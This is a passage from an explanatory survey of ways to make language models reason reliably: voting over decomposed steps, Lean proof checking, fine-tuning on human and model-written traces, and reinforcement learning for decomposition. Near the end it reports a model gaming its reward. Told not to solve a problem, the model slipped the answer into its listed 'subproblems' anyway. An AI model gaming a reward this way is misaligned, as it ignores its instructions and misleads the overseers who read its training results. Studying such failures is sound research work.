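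The extra context makes a large difference on hard moves. In a puzzle with 15 pieces of each colour, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Isolating each call keeps out irrelevant text, but it can also remove context the model needs to get a step right.

However, lookahead used about 7 million tokens per solution for n = 13, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone. It also runs only when the first answers disagree, so it misses unanimous wrong answers. Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the number of first answers from 17 to 70 for GPT-5.2 to solve puzzles with 17 pieces of each colour. They also found that different models have trouble with largely different moves, so combining votes from several models might help, but they did not test this.

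A simpler check, counting the cells in each row with a line of code, would catch o4-mini's typical mistake, because a row that has lost a piece is one cell too short. MAKER does something similar in the Towers of Hanoi, where its format check rejects any state that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Such checks compare an answer with a rule of the puzzle instead of with other answers, so they work even when most of the answers are wrong in the same way.

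### What MAKER received in advance

The researchers gave MAKER the method for solving the puzzle and defined one move as one step. Cognizant describes the result as flawless execution of a known plan. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with that method could write a short program to list every move. They chose the puzzle to measure reliability over a long task, and it works well for that. But the run does not test Wentworth's objection that finding the right division is the hard part.

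Each move also had a single correct answer in a fixed format, which made votes easy to count. Two good summaries of a medical study, or two correct programs, will almost never match word for word. In *DIANOIA* (2026), a study of systems that make several model calls, voting among five samples added only 2.0 points on a programming test and 0.5 on a test of using software tools. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model decide which answers mean the same thing. That would extend voting to other tasks, but the model would make some errors in judging the answers.

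A preliminary experiment relaxed the first restriction. To multiply large numbers, the system used some model calls to propose ways to split the problem in two and others to vote on the proposals, then repeated this on each half. As k rose, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy reached 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit ones. This is a step toward having the system decide how to split a problem, although multiplication is well structured and has many known ways to split it.

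MAKER splits a task into steps, as people do, but little else about it resembles how people work. Meyerson and colleagues advise against giving model calls human-level roles. They recommend tiny "micro-roles", each defined by a single step, to exploit the "machine-like nature" of language models. MAKER requests each move several times in separate calls and discards answers that run too long. Its reliability came from this kind of error correction, which engineers also use in data storage and communications. The result shows that very high reliability on a long task doesn't require imitating people beyond splitting the task. The study did not compare micro-roles with human-like ones, so it doesn't show that human-like roles would do worse.

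### Replacing the vote with a proof checker

Mathematics offers a much stronger check than voting. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or a model writes a statement and its proof as code, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. The check doesn't depend on how popular an argument is. If a model finds a valid proof 40% of the time, four checked attempts will produce at least one valid proof with probability 1 − 0.6^4, or 87%, compared with a 16% chance that the vote in the earlier example picked the right answer.

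Proofs also divide into lemmas, smaller statements used to prove a larger one. A toy example in *Seed-Prover* (2025), which describes a system from ByteDance, proves that 1 + 2 = 3 from two lemmas, 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + (1 + 1) = 3. Lean can check each lemma separately, so the system always has a list of what it has and hasn't proved, and it can combine lemmas from different attempts. An accepted lemma gives the same kind of feedback as the clicking dial in Simon's example of the safe.

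In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) used one model to divide a theorem into parts and another to prove them. The large general model DeepSeek-V3 first planned a proof in ordinary language, then wrote the plan in Lean as a series of intermediate claims. After each claim it put "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A program turned each claim into a separate problem, with the earlier claims as assumptions. A model about a hundredth of the size then tried to prove the claims one by one. Once it had proved them all, the program could assemble a complete proof for Lean to check.

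This produced proofs of hundreds of theorems that the small model had failed to prove as a whole. That is good evidence that splitting helps, though the small model also benefited from a plan by a much larger one. Ren and colleagues used these proofs to train their final model, which writes complete proofs by itself. On 244 competition-style problems, it found a valid proof for 82.4% within 32 attempts each and 88.9% within 8,192. It also solved 49 of 658 problems based on the Putnam competition for university students.

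A checker can pick out a single correct attempt among 8,192, which a vote would miss. In 2025, however, problems were still harder to solve in a form that Lean could check. Of 15 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the specialised model proved six, even though the formal versions included the answers, while DeepSeek-V3 found the right answer to eight by ordinary reasoning and majority voting.

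Ren and colleagues say that splitting a theorem into lemmas mirrors how people construct proofs. *Aristotle* (2025) describes another prover that plans in ordinary language and learns from Lean's feedback, and cites the prover's similarity to Seed-Prover as evidence that this combination is crucial. But Aristotle builds a proof one step at a time, while Seed-Prover writes a whole proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. Over the preceding two years, these two approaches had alternated in the lead on standard tests. With a reliable checker, very small steps seem to matter less than they did for MAKER.

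By 2026, similar methods also worked for research mathematics. *LEAP* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that produced a checked proof for a problem posed by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. The problem asks whether the one-way connections in certain networks can be divided into three loops, each visiting every point once. A language model first wrote a version of the known proof in ordinary prose. LEAP then divided the argument into a graph of smaller claims, translated them into Lean, and revised them until the whole proof passed Lean's checks, without anyone writing formal proofs by hand.

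In that case the argument already existed, but LEAP also solved all nine of a set of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, given only the formal statements and definitions, with no reference proofs or web search. Another DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, had already solved the same nine, so the result doesn't show how LEAP would do on problems that no system has solved.

These methods can handle long proofs. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translated the main theorems of two research papers on Erdős problems into Lean and proved 258 lemmas and theorems, in about 27,000 lines of code. If each of the 258 had been an unchecked argument with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all were sound would have been about 7%.

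The lemmas in a machine's proof are not always the ones a person would choose. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains one of Aristotle's Lean proofs to human readers and matches its written lemmas to those in the code. Some have a single counterpart, but others correspond to several Lean lemmas or appear only inside the proof of another result. Lean accepts either way of organising a proof, so checking alone does not encourage human-like reasoning.

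### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes a particular statement. A formal version of the parcel errand could include the walking and queuing times but leave out the opening hours. The theorem "anyone who leaves home by 13:20 reaches the station by 14:10" would then follow from 10 + 15 + 25 = 50, and Lean would accept the proof even though the traveller would still miss the train. Contradictory assumptions are even worse. If the formal version accidentally made the post office both open and closed at 13:30, one could prove that the traveller arrives at any time.

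Badly stated lemmas are less dangerous. If a lemma doesn't mean what the model intended, either it still helps prove the theorem or the complete proof fails the check. Dividing the proof poorly wastes effort but can't make a false theorem pass, so people only need to check the final statement and the definitions and assumptions it depends on. Judges in Ought's film-review experiment had a much weaker guarantee, because every step could look sound while the conclusion was false.

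Mathematicians had to do this in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, made with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

1. The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
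2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid.

Software can settle the last three grounds. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that all 175,187 files of the proof compiled and that its main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Without the second check, a proof could assume its conclusion as an extra axiom. Two independently written checkers also accepted the full proof. For the third ground, volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two programs compared it with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves. One was Comparator, which Lean had launched only in June.

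The first ground required people to check the statement. It came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had already examined it. Alpöge also proved versions with new statements for a wider family of functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines all of these statements, about twenty lines in total, and shows how much one symbol can change their meaning. Two of the new statements concern points where a function equals zero, but only those whose first coordinate is strictly greater than 0. Allowing 0 as well would make the statements false, because there are counterexamples with first coordinate 0. That mistake would have made a proof impossible, but excluding too many points could have produced an easier theorem that passed every automatic check.

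Reading twenty lines is far easier than reading 17 million, but this shortcut works only because mathematicians can state precisely what they want to prove. In Ought's iron supplement example, software could confirm the arithmetic in a trial's results. But there is no agreed formal way to state whether the trial's participants resemble the user enough for those results to apply, so a person or a model still has to judge that step.

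## Training on reasoning written by people

Fine-tuning on demonstrations is meant to change what a model writes, while a checker catches mistakes after the model has made them. Fine-tuning looks like the most direct way to pass on human habits, provided that people who are good at a kind of problem can write down how they think.

The training reduces a quantity called the loss. For a problem x and a demonstration made of tokens y₁ to y_T, it is

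loss = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_(T−1))],

where p is the probability the model currently gives to the demonstration's next token. If every solution to a parcel errand starts by listing the fixed times, training makes the model more likely to start that way too.

The formula applies equally to good habits and turns of phrase. A token to which the model assigned a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it assigned 1% adds 4.6, whether the token reflects a clever idea or the writer's preference for "hence" over "so". A step that the writer took mentally but never wrote down adds nothing.

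Developers often train on another model's traces instead of reasoning written by people. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes fine-tuning on curated traces from a large reasoning model as an effective way to train smaller ones. The smaller model can learn human problem-solving habits from these traces only if the larger model has them, which it may not.

### Fifty problems, written up four times

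Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tested whether people could write the traces instead. The team, which included researchers at the chip company Nvidia, took 50 problems from an online forum for competition mathematics. Volunteers who had once competed themselves, and were now students, professors and engineers, wrote solutions that went through four versions:

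1. Detailed solutions that recorded the solver's thinking. The volunteers had instructions not to copy the style of reasoning models.
2. The same solutions in marked phases, such as restating the problem, trying a straightforward approach, hitting an obstacle ("But wait...") and trying another approach.
3. An added phase for special cases, in which the solver first tackles a much simpler version of the problem. The researchers call this "going back to the first grade".
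4. A reordering, so that each step appeared when a solver might have discovered it.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with no special training in reasoning, on each version and tested it on 256 problems from two American competitions. In the table, pass@1 is an average over 64 attempts per problem, and the last column shows the score for the most common of the 64 answers.

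| Training data | Solutions | Average tokens | Pass@1 (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| Human, version 2 | 50 | 2,840 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Human, version 3 | 50 | 3,088 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| Human, version 4 | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Version 4, edited by a model with instructions | 50 | 2,591 | 7.8 | 18.0 |
| Version 4, edited by a model with instructions and examples | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0 | 15.6 |
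| Written by a non-reasoning model | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| Written by a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3 | 33.6 |
| Comparison: Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger non-reasoning model | – | – | 11.7 | 16.1 |

After training on 50 traces from a reasoning model, the base model scored well above a mathematics model more than twice its size, and 20 traces were enough for it to score 17.1%. None of the human-written versions produced nearly as good a result. Adding human structure didn't help, since the first and least structured of these versions scored higher than the others.

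The models trained on human solutions do better when each answer is chosen by a vote over several attempts. With voting, Version 1 scores 15.2%, almost as high as the larger model. Training on human solutions apparently left the model able to reach many of the right answers but made any single attempt unreliable.

Length doesn't explain the gap. When Du and colleagues trained the model on QwQ traces averaging 2,421 tokens, shorter than any of the four human versions, it still scored 19.7%. Traces averaging about 6,000 tokens raised the score only modestly, to 23.3%.

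Other controls changed the result just as little. Traces that ended in a wrong answer worked as well as correct ones (21.2%). Traces for only ten problems, with five solutions each, worked equally well (21.2%). Deleting the ten most common reflective phrases, such as "but wait", left the score at 18.7%.

Adding such phrases to other text didn't work. The researchers asked a non-reasoning model to write in a "human-like reasoning style", with self-doubt, trial and error and checks, which produced the 4,953 solutions in the table. They then had it add several self-checks to each solution, or insert mistakes and correct them. Scores stayed between 11.1% and 12.4%. The edited solutions averaged only about 1,400 tokens, so their length may explain some of the shortfall. Still, the phrases that make a trace look reflective seem to matter little in either direction.

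### Why the human solutions taught so little

Du and colleagues suggest that people usually write up a solution after they have found it, so the write-up gives conclusions before the steps that led to them and leaves out the search. A reasoning model's trace, by contrast, contains the tokens the model generated on the way to its answer, including the dead ends. A model trained on human write-ups has to produce the next step without the scratch work the writer did elsewhere.

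That is plausible, but version 4 was meant to fix this, and it scored 4.5%, up from 3.9% for the previous version. Perhaps people can't reconstruct the order of discovery from a finished solution. Recordings of people thinking aloud, like those Li and colleagues collected, would be a better record, but the experiment did not include any. The researchers also blame inconsistent style, because several people wrote the 50 solutions, while one model wrote all 50 QwQ traces.

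Another explanation is that human text differs greatly from what the model would have written, so much of the training goes into changing the model's wording. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning small models on solutions to standard training problems. The researchers used either human solutions, solutions from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model with right final answers, or solutions from the same Gemma model with wrong final answers. For some tests, they also had the Gemma model paraphrase the human solutions without adding anything. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

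| Model trained, and test | Human | Model-written, wrong answers | Model-written, right answers | Human, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, school maths | 29 | 40 | 38 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 39 | 59 | 58 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, competition maths | 17 | 19 | 23 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B, competition maths | 30 | 32 | 34 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, short programs | 40 | 43 | 49 | 45 |
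| Qwen2.5-1.5B, short programs | 28 | 45 | 47 | 46 |

Solutions with wrong answers were better training data than correct human-written ones in every row. One reason is that the reasoning in a solution with a wrong final answer is often mostly sound. The researchers read ten of the Gemma model's solutions with wrong answers and found only minor faults in six. Of ten with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. In one of these four, which counted the possible programmes of four courses, the model chose one more course from three when it needed to choose two. There are three ways to do either, so the total was still correct.

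The other reason is that human solutions are further from what the model would write itself. At the start of training on competition maths, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 to 0.58 on the model-written ones. The last column of the table is the best evidence that wording matters, because paraphrasing kept the human reasoning and improved the results wherever the researchers tried it. For Gemma-2-9B, paraphrased human solutions were the best training data. The model edits in the Nvidia experiment also fit this explanation. They raised the result for version 4 from 4.5% to as much as 10.0%, even though one of them cut its length by more than half.

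Closeness can't be the whole explanation, though. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, was only slightly lower for the paraphrases than for the originals (3.87 versus 4.00), so clarity or consistency must also account for some of the improvement. Solutions that the Gemma model generated with deliberately invented formulas had a low starting loss of 0.59, but training on them reduced accuracy to 8%. Correctness also mattered on a number puzzle that needs an exact sequence of operations, where Gemma-2-2B reached 36% accuracy after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones. Chandra and colleagues report the best test score each model reached during training, which inflates all the results, and their largest model had nine billion weights.

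If training on traces closer to a model's own helps, training on its own traces should help more. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, compared a model's own traces with those of a far stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, while teaching reasoning models to write less on easy problems. One model trained on 1,000 of its own traces, shortened where a simpler model could solve the problem with less reasoning, scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME and 53.3% on HMMT, another competition. When trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, it scored 43.3% and 26.7%.

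These tests have 30 problems each, so the AIME gap amounts to two problems. All the scores in this comparison are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a single attempt per problem. The study's main results average 16 attempts, and in them what appears to be the same model and method scores 32.7% on HMMT, not 53.3%. Outside traces also did better in some cases in the main results. For a 32-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, they raised average accuracy from 51.6% to 57.2%, while the model's own shortened traces left it at 50.9%. Fan and colleagues didn't try human traces, so their results support the distance explanation only indirectly.

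The Nvidia result could partly reflect how the researchers trained the model. They chose the training settings that worked best for QwQ traces, then used them for everything. The settings had a large effect. QwQ traces gave only 6.5% with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) ten times higher, and 8.5% with one ten times lower. Human solutions, which were probably less predictable to the model, might have needed different settings. The model also went through all 50 solutions 50 times, which gave it many chances to pick up individual writers' quirks.

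The experiment covered one base model, one subject and 50 problems. When the researchers repeated the QwQ training on versions with 7 and 14 billion weights, the smaller did worse than the 72-billion-weight comparison model and the larger only slightly better, so even the good traces didn't work at every size. Nobody in these studies tried thousands of human traces in a consistent style, or a much larger model. Du and colleagues remain optimistic that carefully curated human reasoning could work, and they released their data so others can try. For now, the evidence suggests that a model is unlikely to acquire human problem-solving habits from a small set of good human write-ups. It's much weaker evidence that the habits themselves are at fault, because the paraphrased solutions did well.

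### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the demonstrations it skipped

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek argue, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that a model trained to replicate human thinking can do no better than its examples, and may never find better methods that people don't use. They add in the supplement that people's answers often leave out reflection and checking. They therefore trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, without human demonstrations. They rewarded it for correct final answers and for keeping the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections, but set no rules for the reasoning itself.

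During training, R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches, although this stage used no human demonstrations. A model can therefore develop these habits without a separate set of demonstrations. Human writing still influenced R1-Zero, because its base model was trained on a great deal of human mathematics and code, including many worked solutions. The base model's training data also included some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

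R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the main languages of the base model's training text. The model was also weak at writing and at following instructions. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand demonstrations before any reinforcement learning.

R1-Zero produced most of the reasoning in these demonstrations. DeepSeek kept its traces that were readable and reached the right answer. Human annotators rewrote some in a natural, conversational style, a language model used those as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek preferred traces that began by working out what the problem was, then reasoned in detail with reflection and verification. These traces also used "I", where R1-Zero tended to write "we" or no pronoun. People therefore shaped the style and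 some of the order of the reasoning, but the mathematics came from the model, unlike in the paraphrasing experiment, where a model reworded reasoning supplied by people.

DeepSeek says the motive was mainly to make the product more pleasant to use. In the supplement, it warns that the lively first-person style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the style mostly reflects the company's design choices rather than human-like intelligence. It also says there that R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors".

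The cost of this restyling is hard to read from the published scores:

| Test (pass@1, %) | R1-Zero | After the demonstrations | After the first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese maths olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |

The model in the second column had not yet had any reinforcement learning of its own, so the fall from 77.9% to 59.0% doesn't show that the human style did damage. The better comparison is with the base model's 15.6%, which makes a few thousand demonstrations look very effective. They also raised the score on a test of following instructions from R1-Zero's 46.6% to 71.7%. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower reasoning scores to the small number of demonstrations.

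The final R1 model slightly overtook R1-Zero on the AIME but stayed behind on the other two tests. This is consistent with the idea that human style limits a model, but R1 had also trained on writing, conversation and safety, any of which could have had the same effect. In a separate test of readability, DeepSeek rewarded a smaller model for keeping to one language, and its maths scores held steady while its coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek never trained a model on purely human reasoning for comparison, so its original hypothesis remains untested.

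### Correcting a trace where it departs from an instruction

These results suggest adding structure to a model's reasoning while leaving its style alone. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, do this by correcting a few words at a time. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The model receives a problem with an instruction about how to reason, and writes a trace.
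2. An editor, which is either a simple program or OpenAI's GPT-5, finds the first place where the trace breaks the instruction and replaces as little text as possible.
3. The model continues from the corrected text. If it breaks the instruction again, the editor makes another correction, up to ten in all.
4. Training teaches the model only the corrected words.

For example, if the model is told to reason in Chinese but starts in English, the editor replaces the opening with Chinese and lets the model continue. The corrections average less than two tokens. The loss is −ln p(y* | s), averaged over the corrections, where s is the text up to the mistake and y* is the correction. A second term penalises the model for changing the probabilities it gives to the rest of the trace, which preserves its usual way of writing.

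The researchers used six instructions that a program or another model can check, such as writing only in capitals, avoiding commas or staying within a word limit. They tested Qwen3-32B on these, on the same instructions with a different set of questions, and on three instructions left out of training. They also gave it olympiad problems with no such instruction, to see whether the training had made it worse at mathematics. The table gives the percentage of traces that followed the instruction, and its last column gives the percentage of correct answers.

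| Training | Trained instructions | New questions | Unseen instructions | Olympiad maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 21 | 2 | 61 |
| Imitating whole traces by GPT-5 | 92 | 97 | 63 | 43 |
| Imitating the model's own corrected traces in full | 40 | 57 | 5 | 61 |
| Reinforcement learning for compliance | 64 | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Corrections only, collected once | 87 | 97 | 68 | 57 |
| Corrections only, renewed during training | 97 | 95 | 34 | 59 |

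Training on whole traces from GPT-5 taught the model the instructions well but lowered its mathematics score by 18 points. Yakovleva and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in how the two models reason. This is the clearest sign in these studies that imitating complete traces, even from a stronger reasoner, can damage what a model already does well.

The third and fifth rows used the same traces, so their results differ because of what the model was trained to predict. If a 3,000-token trace contains five two-token corrections, only ten tokens are corrections, and the model would have written almost all the rest anyway. When the model trains on the whole trace, that other text probably outweighs the corrections.

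Renewing the corrections gave the best results on the trained instructions but halved compliance with the unseen ones. The researchers think this is because, once the model had stopped making its first mistakes, the new corrections covered only the remaining mistakes on the six training instructions. Without the penalty on other changes, the fixed set of corrections produced 30% compliance with unseen instructions instead of 68%.

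The unseen instructions are closer to problem-solving habits than writing in capitals is. One is to compare two approaches before choosing one, which the model trained on the fixed set did 89% of the time. Another is to write an analysis of the question, a draft, a check and a final answer in labelled sections, which the same model did 53% of the time.

In a separate experiment, the researchers taught the model the familiar human routine of drafting a response, reviewing it against the user's requirements, and revising it to fix any faults. Here the editor also corrected reviews that missed something. The untrained model never completed the routine when told to, while the trained model did so in 92% of its responses. On requests with a single requirement of a kind seen in training, such as avoiding certain words, accuracy rose from 85% to 96%. On kinds not seen in training, it fell from 93%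 to 91%, a difference that could be chance.

The model had learned to carry out a review much better than to find faults. It flagged and revised only 18% of the 631 first drafts that broke a requirement. These revisions fixed the problem 62% of the time, so about one faulty draft in nine ended up correct.

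## Reinforcement learning that builds in decomposition and self-checking

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards trains a model on its own attempts, which avoids the unfamiliar wording that seems to have made human solutions poor training data. But the model then sees no examples of habits it lacks.

### Why training strengthens what a model already tries

In a widely used form of this training, the model makes several attempts at each problem, each with a reward *r* that is usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. An attempt's advantage compares its reward with the rest of the group:

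A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for attempts with a negative advantage. Suppose a model tries the parcel errand eight times and gets it right twice. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only the correct attempts began by listing the fixed times, training makes the model more likely to begin that way.

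Every token in a correct attempt gets the same credit, whether or not the list contributed to the success. A habit therefore becomes more common if it appears more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones. A habit that appears in none of the attempts gets no credit. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The restriction isn't absolute, because changing the weights also changes the probability of text the model hasn't written yet, and small shifts can add up to behaviour that looks new. But if the model almost never shows a habit, training will rarely have a chance to reward it.

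### Four habits in a number game

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* to explain why similar models respond so differently to the same training. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

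The researchers had a language model count four habits in the traces: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting, and backward chaining (working back from the target). Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. A Llama model with 70 billion weights showed them more often than the smaller Llama, but still rarely backtracked. Each training step covered 256 puzzles with four attempts per puzzle, so a habit that appeared once in a thousand attempts would appear about once per step, and would not be reinforced if that attempt failed.

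To find out whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues gave the models the habits first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to Countdown games in prescribed styles, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on 1,000 solutions in each style before starting reinforcement learning. They call this priming. There were five styles:

- backtracking only
- backtracking with verification
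- backtracking with subgoal setting
- backtracking with backward chaining
- all four habits together

Priming with these habits allowed Llama to match Qwen. Two control datasets were used to test whether the extra text alone was responsible. One had empty traces, and the other had traces of placeholder tokens as long as the solutions with all four habits. Llama reached only about 30% to 35% after priming with either control. Empty traces also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits it had started with.

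The researchers also primed Llama only with solutions that used all four habits but reached wrong answers, and it did as well as when primed with correct solutions. This makes sense if priming only has to supply things to try, because the reward later favors the attempts that work. It also fits Du and colleagues' earlier finding that traces ending in wrong answers were as useful for fine-tuning as correct ones.

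A final test tried to teach the habits through more general training text. Backtracking and verification were rare in a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages. The researchers sorted documents from one collection into those that showed the habits and those that barely did, then had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups as questions with thoughts and answers, producing 8.3 million tokens for each. After further training on the set rich in habits, followed by reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama again matched Qwen. With the other set, it improved little. However, the researchers had instructed the rewriting model to include the habits in the first set, so the two sets differed more than two groups of ordinary web pages would.

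These tests are good evidence that, in this game, a model's starting habits affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning. They are weaker evidence about decomposition, because every successful priming style included backtracking, so the experiment never tested subgoal setting without it. When the researchers primed Llama with all four habits at once, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Subgoal setting and backward chaining did last when each was paired only with backtracking.

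Countdown may favour this outcome. With only three or four starting numbers, a player can try combinations one after another and check each with a single comparison to the target, so intermediate goals save little effort. Gandhi and colleagues expect the most useful habits to differ in other tasks, such as programming.

In a broader study, *Reasoning Curriculum*, Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025) found subgoal setting nearly everywhere. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, science, code, logic, simulation and tables, and compared reinforcement learning on all subjects at once with two longer schedules. One began with fine-tuning on 10,000 correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and the other followed that fine-tuning with a stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. Average scores rose with each added stage, from 55.1% to 57.7% to 61.3% for Qwen and from 41.9% to 47.0%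 to 51.5% for Llama.

Subgoal setting appeared in nearly 100% of responses under many of these conditions, so it can't explain why some models did better. The full schedule generally produced more checking and backtracking. In a few subjects, though, models that had skipped the mathematics stage checked and backtracked about as often but still scored lower. Pang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning taught these models the surface pattern without the skill. The full schedule also included an extra stage of training, which may account for some of its advantage.

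Llama gained almost nothing from the training schedule designed for Qwen. It improved after the researchers switched to a version that already followed instructions and trained it on medium problems before hard ones. Starting with medium problems should help if a model needs some successes before reinforcement learning has anything to strengthen.

### Training a model to divide problems

Developers can require decomposition and train the model to do it well, instead of waiting for it to appear. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits each attempt into two calls to the same model. In the division call, the model lists subproblems without solving them. In the solution call, it receives the original problem and the list, works through the subproblems in order, and gives a final answer. For each training problem,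 the model writes four lists and eight solutions per list, for a total of 32 solutions.

A solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Nobody has reference answers for the subproblems, so the program can't check them. A list earns a reward only if it meets three conditions:

1. A program can read its format.
2. It contains at least three subproblems.
3. At least one of its eight solutions reaches the correct answer. (This condition applies only if some list for the problem has led to a correct answer.)

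Rewarding correct answers alone did not sustain decomposition. Without the minimum of three, the model stopped producing useful subproblems as training went on and went back to solving the problem directly in the solution call.

Their first version of the third condition failed in a different way. It rewarded a list by the share of its eight solutions that were correct, and the most helpful list by that measure is one that contains the answer. The model was explicitly told not to solve the problem. But when asked to divide the problem of adding 53.463 to 12.9873 and rounding to the nearest thousandth, it wrote the sum as "subproblem 1", rounded it in "subproblem 2", and gave the final answer in "subproblem 5".

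Requiring only one success in eight attempts weakens the incentive to give the answer away. Suppose a genuine list leads to the right answer 30% of the time, and a list that gives the answer away does so 90% of the time. Under the first rule, giving the answer away raises the expected reward from 0.3 to 0.9. Under the revised rule, the genuine list already earns the reward with probability 1 − 0.7^8, or 94%, so giving the answer away adds little. The incentive remains on very hard problems, where a genuine list that works 2% of the time earns the reward only 15% of the time.

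Liang and colleagues also offer a proof that rewarding the final answer favours correct subproblem solutions. The proof assumes that solving one more subproblem never makes a correct final answer less likely, which is reasonable if the model uses its subproblem solutions. But it also relies on the unstated assumption that success on one subproblem doesn't come at the expense of another. If a model has room to do only one of two subproblems well, the reward will favour the more important one, and correct solutions to the other will be associated with wrong final answers.

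The table shows average scores on four mathematics competitions. Pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct.

| Model and training | Ordinary reasoning: pass@1 | Dividing: pass@1 | Ordinary reasoning: pass@32 | Dividing: pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 5.6 | 0.4 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 8.2 | 10.4 | 27.0 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 42.7 | 40.2 | 72.1 | 71.9 |
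| Qwen3-4B, trained | 37.5 | 46.1 | 69.0 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, longer run on hard problems | 49.9 | 51.3 | 76.9 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions, then trained | 52.2 | 53.5 | 79.7 | 82.1 |

"Untrained" here means before this reinforcement learning, since both models had already been trained to follow instructions. Dividing problems into parts reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score to nearly zero before this training but gave it a small advantage afterward.

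In the main result, Qwen3-4B scored 46.1% after learning to divide problems, 8.6 points higher than the 37.5% it scored after ordinary training. Most of that lead came from ordinary training making the model worse. The model scored 42.7% before training, so ordinary training lowered its score by 5.2 points, while learning to divide raised it by 3.4. The limit of 8,192 tokens per training attempt may have hurt ordinary reasoning, which tends to run longer. In the longer run, which had twice that limit, ordinary training raised the score to 49.9%.

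That run is also a fairer comparison, because both methods had 32 attempts per problem. The pass@1 gap was 1.4 points, and 1.3 points when both methods started from a stronger model's solutions. Gaps this small could easily change from one training run to the next.

The advantage in pass@32 is larger, at 4.7 and 2.4 points. Different lists lead the model to try different approaches, which makes it more likely that one of them works. With a fixed total of 1,024 attempts, the researchers got better results from many lists with a few solutions each than from a few lists with many solutions each. Trained decomposition therefore seems most useful when something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the right answer from several attempts.

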